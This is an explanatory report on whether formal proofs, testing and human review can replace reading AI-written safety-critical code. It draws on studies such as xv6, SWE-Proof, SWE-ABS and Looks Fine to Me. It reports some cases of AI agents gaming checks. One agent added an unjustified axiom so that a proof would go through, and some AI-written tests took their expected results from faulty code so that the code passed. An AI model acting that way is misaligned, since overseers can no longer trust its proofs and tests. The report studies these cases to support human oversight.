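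The 20 years of work and the 102 days aren't directly comparable, because the two projects proved different theorems and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had long experience of verifying systems. They designed the overall approach themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. When they gave an agent a goal they hadn't fully thought through, it sometimes wrote new lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof.

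Anthropic has tried a narrower kind of proof on much more software. Working with the verification company Theorem, it had Claude prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries won't crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). One bug this exposed, in an image decoder, took about 64 megabytes of input to trigger. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated Linux environment. They also establish less than the xv6 theorem, since a dose calculator can run without crashing and still return ten times the right dose.

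### Success rates

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) asked agents to write both code and proofs for 43 projects based on real software, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the projects. The other projects mostly needed facts that held across the whole project, which the agent failed to discover. Newer models would probably finish more.

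In three of the projects, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new code was correct but slower. In a brake controller, slower code could miss a deadline that nobody had put in the specification.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from Python projects. The model wrote changes that passed hidden tests for 85% of the issues, but for nearly a third of those changes, AI auditors found an input on which the change behaved differently from the accepted human fix. When given a correct formal specification, the model passed the tests for 95% of the issues, and almost all of those changes came with a valid proof. With a specification in structured English it passed the tests for 98%, but only 80% of the changes also survived the audit. This is good evidence that the exactness of a formal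 specification matters, not just the extra information it contains.

The advantage disappeared when the model had to write the specification itself. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

Proving code against a good specification is becoming routine. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (October 2026) describes a model trained on a verifier's results. Its success rate on SWE-Proof tasks it hadn't trained on rose from 56.3% to 100%. Teams don't necessarily need a leading company's model. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that Gemma 4-31B, whose weights anyone can download, reached a 91% verification rate on algorithmic problems.

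### What people still have to review

A team that stops reading proved code has to review the specification instead. The specification is usually shorter, but people make mistakes there too. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 entries, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. If people read code unreliably, they probably read specifications unreliably too.

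Machines can help check specifications. When Ma and colleagues built their benchmark, they checked that each specification rejected the original faulty code and most copies of the correct code into which they had put one small error. A pump manufacturer could similarly check that its specification rejects a function that always returns zero, one that always returns the maximum, and one that mixes up its inputs. These checks would catch an empty specification, but they would not reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

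A well-written rule also makes AI reviewers more useful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to argue, without a proof checker, that the code was correct. It found eight, but when researchers told it which rule the code had to obey, it found all 21.

Someone also has to review a proof's assumptions. The dose limiter's proof takes the maximum as given, so it still holds if the pump's drug library lists 1,000 where it should list 100. It also assumes that the rest of the pump's software uses the limiter's result. Agents can also add assumptions. In the xv6 project, a bug made one function impossible to prove correct, and an agent that hadn't spotted the bug added an axiom, a statement the proof takes as true without justification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich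 caught this because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the main theorem.

They nearly missed a worse problem. Their theorem about recovery from a crash assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover files that the crash might have damaged. A design document mentioned this in a long list of minor details, which neither of them had read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. Agents can write more about a proof than people can read, just as they can with code.

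The hardware model, a formal description of how the processor, memory and devices behave, needs checking too, because a proof about machine code is only as reliable as the model it uses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard model of their processor's instruction set. They compared their own model with an emulator, a real chip and a simulated chip, so even a proof this thorough depends partly on tests.

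Finally, people need to know what the proof does not cover. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes had an AI agent attack a compression program written and proved in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. More than 105 million test runs exposed no memory faults in the proved code. They did expose a memory fault in the Lean runtime, which the program needs, and a flaw in an unproved part that could make the program stop responding. The Csmith researchers had seen much the same in CompCert.

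### Which safety-critical code this fits today

Proof can already replace much of the reading for small functions with exact requirements, such as the dose limiter, a range check on a sensor, or the code that decodes a message between two computers in a car. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets manufacturers use formal proof as evidence for some objectives they would otherwise meet with reviews or tests. Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests on the A380. A manufacturer that did the same with AI-written proofs would still have to satisfy its regulator that the proof checker can be trusted.

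Proofs used to be a burden whenever code or tools changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the proof no longer worked with the latest version of the prover, and repairing it would have taken several days. Ochem gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem's employer, AdaCore, sells the tools involved, but easier repairs would remove one of the main reasons teams have avoided proof.

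Requirements that something happen on time are harder to prove. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel to check that it did. A pacemaker that never sends a pulse would satisfy a requirement never to pace too fast, so a manufacturer also has to prove that each pulse arrives when the heart needs it. That requires a model of the processor's timing and of the heart's signals. Similarly, braking distance depends on tyres and wet roads as well as code. Ye and colleagues left most software with many interacting processes out of their benchmark because it was too hard to translate, so their success rates don't apply to such software.

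A pump manufacturer could therefore reasonably stop reading new versions of the dose limiter's code if a clinician and an independent engineer have approved its specification and assumptions, and no agent can change either without their approval. The case is weaker for the alarm and touchscreen code, because much of what makes an alarm safe, such as whether a tired nurse will notice it, is hard to specify formally. Without a formal specification, the manufacturer would be relying on tests and AI reviewers alone.

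## Whether testing can rule out rare severe failures

Most safety-critical code has no machine-checked proof, so a team that stopped reading it would have to rely mainly on tests. Testing is good at finding frequent failures, but a team may run a huge number of tests without hitting a rare situation that makes a brake controller fail.

### Too many cases to try

The dose limiter described earlier takes two 16-bit numbers, which can form about 4.3 billion pairs. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would test every pair in under five seconds. Two 32-bit numbers, an ordinary size in modern software, can form 2^64 pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and the same computer would need about 584 years to test them all.

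Most controllers also store values between calculations. A single stored 32-bit number multiplies the cases by another 4.3 billion, which brings the testing time to about 2.5 trillion years. Timing adds more cases, because a program may work when the speed reading arrives before the pedal reading but fail when it arrives a millisecond after.

Testers deal with this by sampling. They divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then try a few values from each group and the values on either side of every boundary. Engineers in other fields sample too. If a beam holds ten tonnes, they can assume it will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this reasoning is weaker for software, whose output can change abruptly from one input to the next. A function can handle 41 and 43 correctly but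 fail on 42 because of a special case the tester doesn't know about.

### What coverage measures

Engineers use coverage to measure how much of the code their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. Branch coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. For Level A software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), so the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

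Suppose an infusion pump should sound an alarm if it is running and there is either air in the line or a blockage. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Running | Air | Blockage | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pump is running, tests 1 and 3 only in the air condition, and tests 3 and 4 only in the blockage condition. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full branch coverage, although neither involves a blockage. For a decision with ten separate conditions, MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination takes 1,024.

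Suppose the requirement defines "air" as a bubble of more than 50 microlitres, but the code uses 500. The tester uses a bubble of 1,000 microlitres for "yes" and no bubble for "no". All four tests pass and coverage is complete, yet the pump would let a 400-microlitre bubble through to the patient. A test at 51 microlitres would expose the defect, but MC/DC doesn't require one.

Coverage can't reveal missing code either. If the alarm should also sound when the battery is low and the programmer forgot to include that condition, there is no code for it to cover. DO-178C reduces this risk by making engineers derive their tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests didn't reach. The tests catch the missing alarm only if the requirements mention the low battery.

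### How long a failure-free test has to run

A team can also run the software under realistic conditions, count the failures and estimate how often it fails. Suppose it fails at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

If the true rate is λ or higher, a failure-free run of t hours has at most this probability. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ, the team has to run the software long enough to bring the probability down to 1 − C:

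e^(−λt) = 1 − C

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To claim with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a thousand hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

| Claim: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
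| 100 million hours (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 1 billion hours (flight control) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even if the flight-control target were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the target is less extravagant than it may look.

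Test hours count only for the version tested. After any edit, the count starts again from zero unless somebody can show that the edit doesn't affect the result. A team whose AI agents produce a new version every day can run 24,000 hours of testing per version on 1,000 machines. That supports a claim of less than one failure in 8,000 hours, which is 125,000 times weaker than the flight-control target.

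In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Their reliability target is ten times stricter than the one in the last row of the table.

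Engineers could try to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

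Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. They also cite data from large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

Their own calculation assumes an observer with no prior knowledge of the software. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the software an even chance of running another t hours without one. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer can therefore be about 99% confident that the software won't fail during the next ten-hour flight, which is far too low for an airliner.

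### Ways round the limit

These calculations assume that the team learns about the software only by watching it run. Engineers have proposed several ways to do better.

A nuclear reactor's shutdown system acts only in an emergency, so testers can simulate thousands of emergencies without waiting for real ones. British guidelines from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the formula above, a team can support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free tests, which take three weeks at one a minute. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

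Running tests faster than real time helps less with continuous control. A flight-control program handles at least ten sets of readings a second, or at least 36,000 per hour of flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that even for a much slower system, with one input a minute and tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug that had to be found would take 19 to 66 years.

**Simulation.** Computers have become much cheaper since then. General Motors' autonomy team simulates about 100 years of human driving a day. Even if each of those years is counted as nonstop driving, the team would need more than nine years to reach three billion hours, though it could rent more computers. Twenty years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible, but warned that doubts about the test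 equipment, and about the program that judges whether each answer is right, then limit what anyone can claim. For example, if the simulated road never has ice under fallen leaves, no amount of testing on it will show how the brakes behave in those conditions.

Three teams could write the same program separately, and the aircraft could follow the majority of the three outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it predicts. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini still think that separate versions improve reliability, though by much less than they would if failures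 were independent. AI models trained on much the same code might share even more mistakes, but the experiment predates them.

Testing can't easily establish that versions are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in ten million. A team that tested them for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no shared failure.

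A safeguard that works differently from the software, such as a mechanical valve, is more promising than a second program because it is more plausible that the two will fail independently. If the software fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and the valve on 1 in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in a billion.

A good record on earlier projects is weak evidence that a new product will be reliable enough. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten products and all ten met their reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini show that somebody with no other information should put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the company knows the old ones succeeded. The record is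 weaker evidence still if human programmers wrote the earlier products and AI agents write most of the code for the new one.

**Experience on the road.** Five million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate three billion hours in 600 days, so a manufacturer can eventually measure very low failure rates, but by then the drivers have taken the risk. Releasing the software to 1,000 cars first exposes fewer people, but a month without a failure gives only 30,000 hours, enough to claim less than one failure in 10,000 hours. At a rate just below that, the full fleet could have nearly 500 failures a day.

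IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains. Aviation's DO-178C doesn't ask manufacturers to calculate a failure rate for software. Some engineers defend this omission by arguing that such a rate can't feasibly be measured. Littlewood and Strigini reject that argument because following good practice doesn't show that the software is safe enough. They would rather regulators say when the evidence can't support the required figure and decide openly whether to accept the risk.

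### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-ray treatment by mistake, then quickly changed the entry to electron treatment. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that part of the machine moved to the electron position while other settings remained set for X-rays. The manufacturer later measured a dose of 25,000 rads under these conditions, more than a hundred times an ordinary treatment dose. One of the two patients died three weeks after the overdose.

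The program took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets. It was supposed to detect any edits the operator made to the prescription during that time, but it checked for edits only while a particular flag was on, and it turned the flag off after the first magnet. If the operator finished a correction during the rest of the eight seconds, the screen showed the new treatment, but some of the machine's settings were still for the old one.

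The manufacturer's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault at first. The hospital's physicist had managed it only after practising to type faster, because the operator had entered a great many prescriptions and was much quicker than a newcomer. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about the manufacturer's quality control is incomplete. Its tests may never have included a correction at that speed. A tester could have run every line of code involved by completing one treatment normally and making a few early corrections, without ever editing at the moment that triggered the fault.

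A careful reader could have found the defect. Leveson and Turner reproduce the logic in three short routines, and anyone who follows the flag through them can see that the program clears it too early. The defect would have been easy to miss in a long listing, especially for a reader who checked each routine separately.

The older Therac-20 had the same defect as the Therac-25, and new students at a Chicago teaching centre kept blowing its fuses by editing in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because independent circuits stopped the beam. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. They say most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave something out or mishandle a condition in the system or its surroundings.

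### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which was uncrewed, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into an integer, but the number was too large. The computer that measured the rocket's position and movement then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup computer ran the same software and had already shut down.

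Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They believed the other three were either physically limited or well within the safe range. They were wrong about this variable because Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal speed much faster.

The Ariane 5 inquiry board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the complete flight, software models replaced the real units.

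Review also failed to catch the error. The unprotected conversion was visible in the code, but the Board found no justification for it there, and outside reviewers would have struggled to find the assumption behind it among all the documents. A reader with the trajectory data could have asked how large the number might get, and why the function was running at all, since it did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off. When an AI agent copies a proven function into a new vehicle, somebody likewise needs to check the old assumptions.

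### Tests for AI-written code

Coding benchmarks provide recent evidence of how much ordinary tests miss. SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents 500 real issues from Python projects and counts an issue as solved if the agent's patch passes the project's tests. For *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%.

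One issue asked for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, but a user might supply it as a number, so the official fix converts it to text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

Yu and colleagues found these gaps in two stages. They first had an AI write extra tests, then add more wherever those tests hadn't reached code related to the fix. Next, the AI wrote patches that looked right but were wrong, along with new tests to reject them. The first tests it wrote exposed faulty patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unreached code raised this to 198, and adding tests based on the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Imagining specific mistakes evidently helped much more than reaching more lines. When the researchers examined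 100 rejected patches, they classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

The 19.78% probably overstates how many patches were wrong. The AI could see the official fix when it wrote the new tests, so some may check for details that the issue never mentioned. Yu and colleagues found and corrected such tests in 53 tasks. Without those tasks, the tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the 53 tasks don't show how many good patches the tests rejected. In a smaller sample, Shen and colleagues judged that for 32 of 55 supposedly wrong patches, the issue may not have required what the failing test checked. The patches also came from agents available by the end of 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the password example shows that a real defect can pass a test that a competent maintainer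 wrote.

The results can be much worse when AI writes both the code and the tests. For *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) generated 233,300 short Python programs with Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They kept 6,066 programs with faults that were hard to expose. They then assembled suites of AI-written tests that met a criterion based on statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation testing, which measures how many small, deliberately inserted faults the tests catch.

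Depending on the criterion, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, meaning the faulty program behaved differently from a correct one, but they detected only about 1% to 2%. So even when a test triggered a fault, it nearly always failed to flag the wrong answer.

A test needs an expected result as well as an input. Suppose an AI reads a dose function that wrongly turns 1.5 into 15, and writes a test for it. If the AI takes the expected result from the code, the test will pass when the function returns 15 and fail once somebody corrects the function.

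Hamidi and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the code and asking for expected results based only on the task description. The best detection rate rose to 28.6%, for one model on one benchmark, but 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark stayed below 12%. Only the suites built with mutation testing improved, which is odd, since better expected results ought to help any suite.

These figures don't describe AI-written code in general, because the researchers discarded 43,272 faulty programs whose faults were too easy to find and made half of the prompts defective on purpose to provoke mistakes. The models were also smaller or older than the best available. Even so, the gap between triggering a fault and detecting it is a good reason not to treat passing tests as independent evidence when the code's author also wrote them.

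Hiding the code doesn't help if the author misunderstood the requirement. If an AI takes "maximum rate 100" to mean millilitres an hour when the clinician meant tenths of a millilitre, it will probably write code and tests with the same tenfold error. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases hard to diagnose in AI-written code. Someone who knows what the clinician meant has to check the tests' expected results, which is often faster than reading the code.

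### What a reader can find that tests can't, and the reverse

Someone reading the code may find a defect in an afternoon even if it causes an error only once in 5,000 years, because the defect is always present in the code. Readers can also consider a whole range of values at once. A reader who sees an unprotected conversion can ask how large the number might get, whereas a tester has to pick a number large enough to cause the failure. Readers can also notice a missing alarm, a function that no longer has a purpose, or a test that expects the wrong dose.

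A code reviewer relies on assumptions about how the system behaves, and tests can show that those assumptions are wrong. Running the program on real hardware may reveal that a sensor reports in units other than those in its manual, that a calculation takes too long, or that the compiler has produced faulty machine code. Tests also catch mistakes that a tired reviewer misses.

Neither testing nor human review alone can show that software will fail less than once in a billion hours. Inspectors who miss 35 to 40% of defects can't infer such a low failure rate from finding none. However, a program without dangerous defects won't fail dangerously however long it runs. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence that software has no such defects, and careful review can count in the same way.

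Suppose that after reviewing a change, a team is 90% sure it contains no dangerous defect. The team then tests the change for 30,000 hours without a failure. If the suspected defect would cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours, the test reduces the chance that it exists from 10% to about 0.6%. If the defect would cause a failure only once in a million hours, the chance falls only to 9.7%. Almost all the team's confidence that the rarer defect is absent has to come from review, proof or the design of the system.

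Replacing human review of a brake controller with tests would remove one of the few checks that can find the rarest failures. Reviewers can concentrate on what tests are least likely to verify: the range of each number, data shared by two parts of the program, the order of events, and the source of each expected result. Finding the defect in the Therac-25 required someone to ask what would happen if the operator made a correction after the first magnet was set.

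## How well people find defects in AI-written code

Reviewers can find rare defects that tests miss, but only experiments can show how often they do. The two most detailed recent experiments used short Python programs, and neither recruited participants for their experience with safety-critical systems such as brakes, pumps or aircraft. Their results are therefore at best a rough guide to how well reviewers find defects in safety-critical software.

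### Defects that pass every check

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people aged 19 to 35 as they programmed with a coding agent. Each person completed six tasks, and in each task the agent wrote one function. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks and a comment explained the problem, and in the other two it contained a silent defect. The researchers had planted all the defects and told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

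They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combine overlapping class times in each room | Also combines classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
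| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Keeps the request listed first, not the one made first | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The hardest defect to find was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than". A dose limiter or a sensor range check could easily contain the same mistake. The overall catch rate might have been 8% if all six defects had been that hard, or 75% if all had been as easy as the missing refunds. The reported 39% is an average over these six defects and should not be treated as a general catch rate.

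Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only seven people counted as advanced, and their 57% represents eight defects out of 14. Capers Jones reported a similar rate of 60 to 65% for formal inspections, but the tasks have little in common. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so delegating work to agents doesn't seem to make people better at checking it.

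Participants usually didn't realize when they had failed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect in place. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded, and only one said the opposite. A team lead would learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than by asking how confident they are.

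Neil Perry and colleagues reported overconfidence with AI help as early as 2023, in an experiment in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a further paper on their survey of 239 practitioners, people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment is mainly of historical interest now, because the assistant was far weaker than current ones and the participants were writing code, not reviewing somebody else's.

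The argument for reading every line depends on slower checking catching more defects. Dissanayake and colleagues have some evidence that it does. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But anyone who finds a defect then has to fix it, so some of the extra five minutes must have been spent on the fix.

### Where the checking went wrong

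Very few participants simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 attempts:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by other means, which brings the total to 28.

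The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Most of the people who stopped there reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. For the function that ignores refunds, the supplied example passes every time. A test with a cancelled charge is more relevant, but it also passes because the function handles cancellations correctly. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the function returns the full charge instead of zero.

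Five people got as far as producing output that exposed the defect and then didn't notice what it meant.

Nearly all the successful fixes followed a targeted test or a pointed question to the agent, and at most two came from reading the code alone. Reading may still have helped people choose their tests. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have spent that time reading and thinking, but the keyboard records can't confirm this. A reviewer who opens a pull request in a web browser can read and think as well as these participants could, but often has no convenient way to run the code on an input they suspect it mishandles.

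The participants also differed from independent reviewers in that they had asked for the code themselves and only needed to finish the task. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked the code more in a serious one. An engineer reviewing a brake controller would presumably try harder. However, each participant had only one short function to check and a written list of its requirements, which made the job easier than reviewing a forty-file change usually is.

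### Whether people read AI-written code differently

In a survey mentioned earlier, half of the developers said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking AI code. If they know a machine wrote the code, they might compensate by reading it more carefully.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues used an eye tracker to test whether people read code differently when they believe an AI tool wrote it. The 32 participants worked at 20 software organisations and had seven years' experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all of the code, but some passages carried a label saying that an AI tool had written them, along with the prompt it had supposedly received. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with its label and others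 saw it without. Any difference in how they read it must therefore come from what they believed about its author.

The tracker recorded how long reviewers' eyes rested on the code and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long jumps suggest skimming. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to viewing time on a 25-line passage, about five seconds on a six-line passage, and almost nothing on the simplest passages. It didn't change the length of the jumps. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly.

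That conclusion relies heavily on the length of the jumps. A reviewer who stops longer at every condition to work out what it does would produce the same pattern, and most people would call that thorough. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which looking longer at faulty code was associated with finding more of the faults. In their own study, they planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

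Other experiments have produced mixed results:

- Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings or to the number of comments they left. Saying that the author was junior lowered their ratings of identical code.
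- Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 people whether to accept a suggested revision. Whether the label said "human" or "AI" had no statistically supported effect. In more complex code, people accepted wrong revisions more often.
- An earlier laboratory study with 28 participants did find an effect. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they couldn't reliably recognise machine-written code unaided, but searched and verified more once they knew.

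The Microsoft engineers probably ignored the label because they were used to AI, which 98% of them used to write code. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, until Butler and colleagues required at least one. The number of comments is a poor measure of how many bugs a reviewer found.

Reviewers describe themselves as much stricter than this behaviour suggests. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61% of practitioners said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, and only 19% a human-written one. They may well mean it, but the eye-tracking and Microsoft experiments give reason to doubt that a stated intention to be careful changes much by itself.

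The experiments on labels all changed what reviewers believed about who wrote the code, but none compared how many defects people find in code actually written by an AI and code written by a person. Even in *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers chose the defects rather than using the agent's own mistakes. A direct comparison would take real mistakes from AI and human authors, match them for size and severity, hide who wrote what, and count how many of each the reviewers catch. Without one, the claim that AI mistakes are unusually hard to see rests on developers' impressions and a reasonable theory about how language models write.

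### Automation bias

People who supervise an automated system have to notice that something needs checking before they can check it. If the system is nearly always right, checking takes effort and rarely finds anything, so people check less. They may also start to rely on its output instead of looking at the evidence. Psychologists usually call the first habit complacency and the second automation bias, though in practice the two are hard to separate.

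Much of the research on how well people monitor automation comes from aviation. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people carry out several simulated flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A coding agent that is right week after week could lead reviewers to miss its errors in the same way.

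A second reviewer may not help as much as a team expects. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged. Those crews worked together, so the result applies most directly to reviewers who see each other's verdicts. On many teams, the second reviewer of a pull request can see that the tests have passed and that a colleague has already approved. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has finished would make the two reviews more independent.

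One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on the required automated check and some test cases, explaining that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others ran tests they had asked the agent to write, so the agent that wrote the code also determined what was checked. An AI reviewer's comments can also narrow attention. In the experiment described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who received an automated review tended to focus on the places it pointed to.

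A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the difference suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%).

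### Approvals that rise with practice

Reviewers work with the same agents for months, much longer than the hour or two of a laboratory session. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth. Approval rates rose for about half of the 400 people, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest.

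Either complacency or better code would produce this pattern. Agents were improving during those months, and reviewers who also wrote the requests may have learned to write clearer ones or to give agents only suitable tasks. Reviewers may also have held back sound changes at first because they looked unfamiliar, then learned to recognise them as sound, in which case they were right to approve more.

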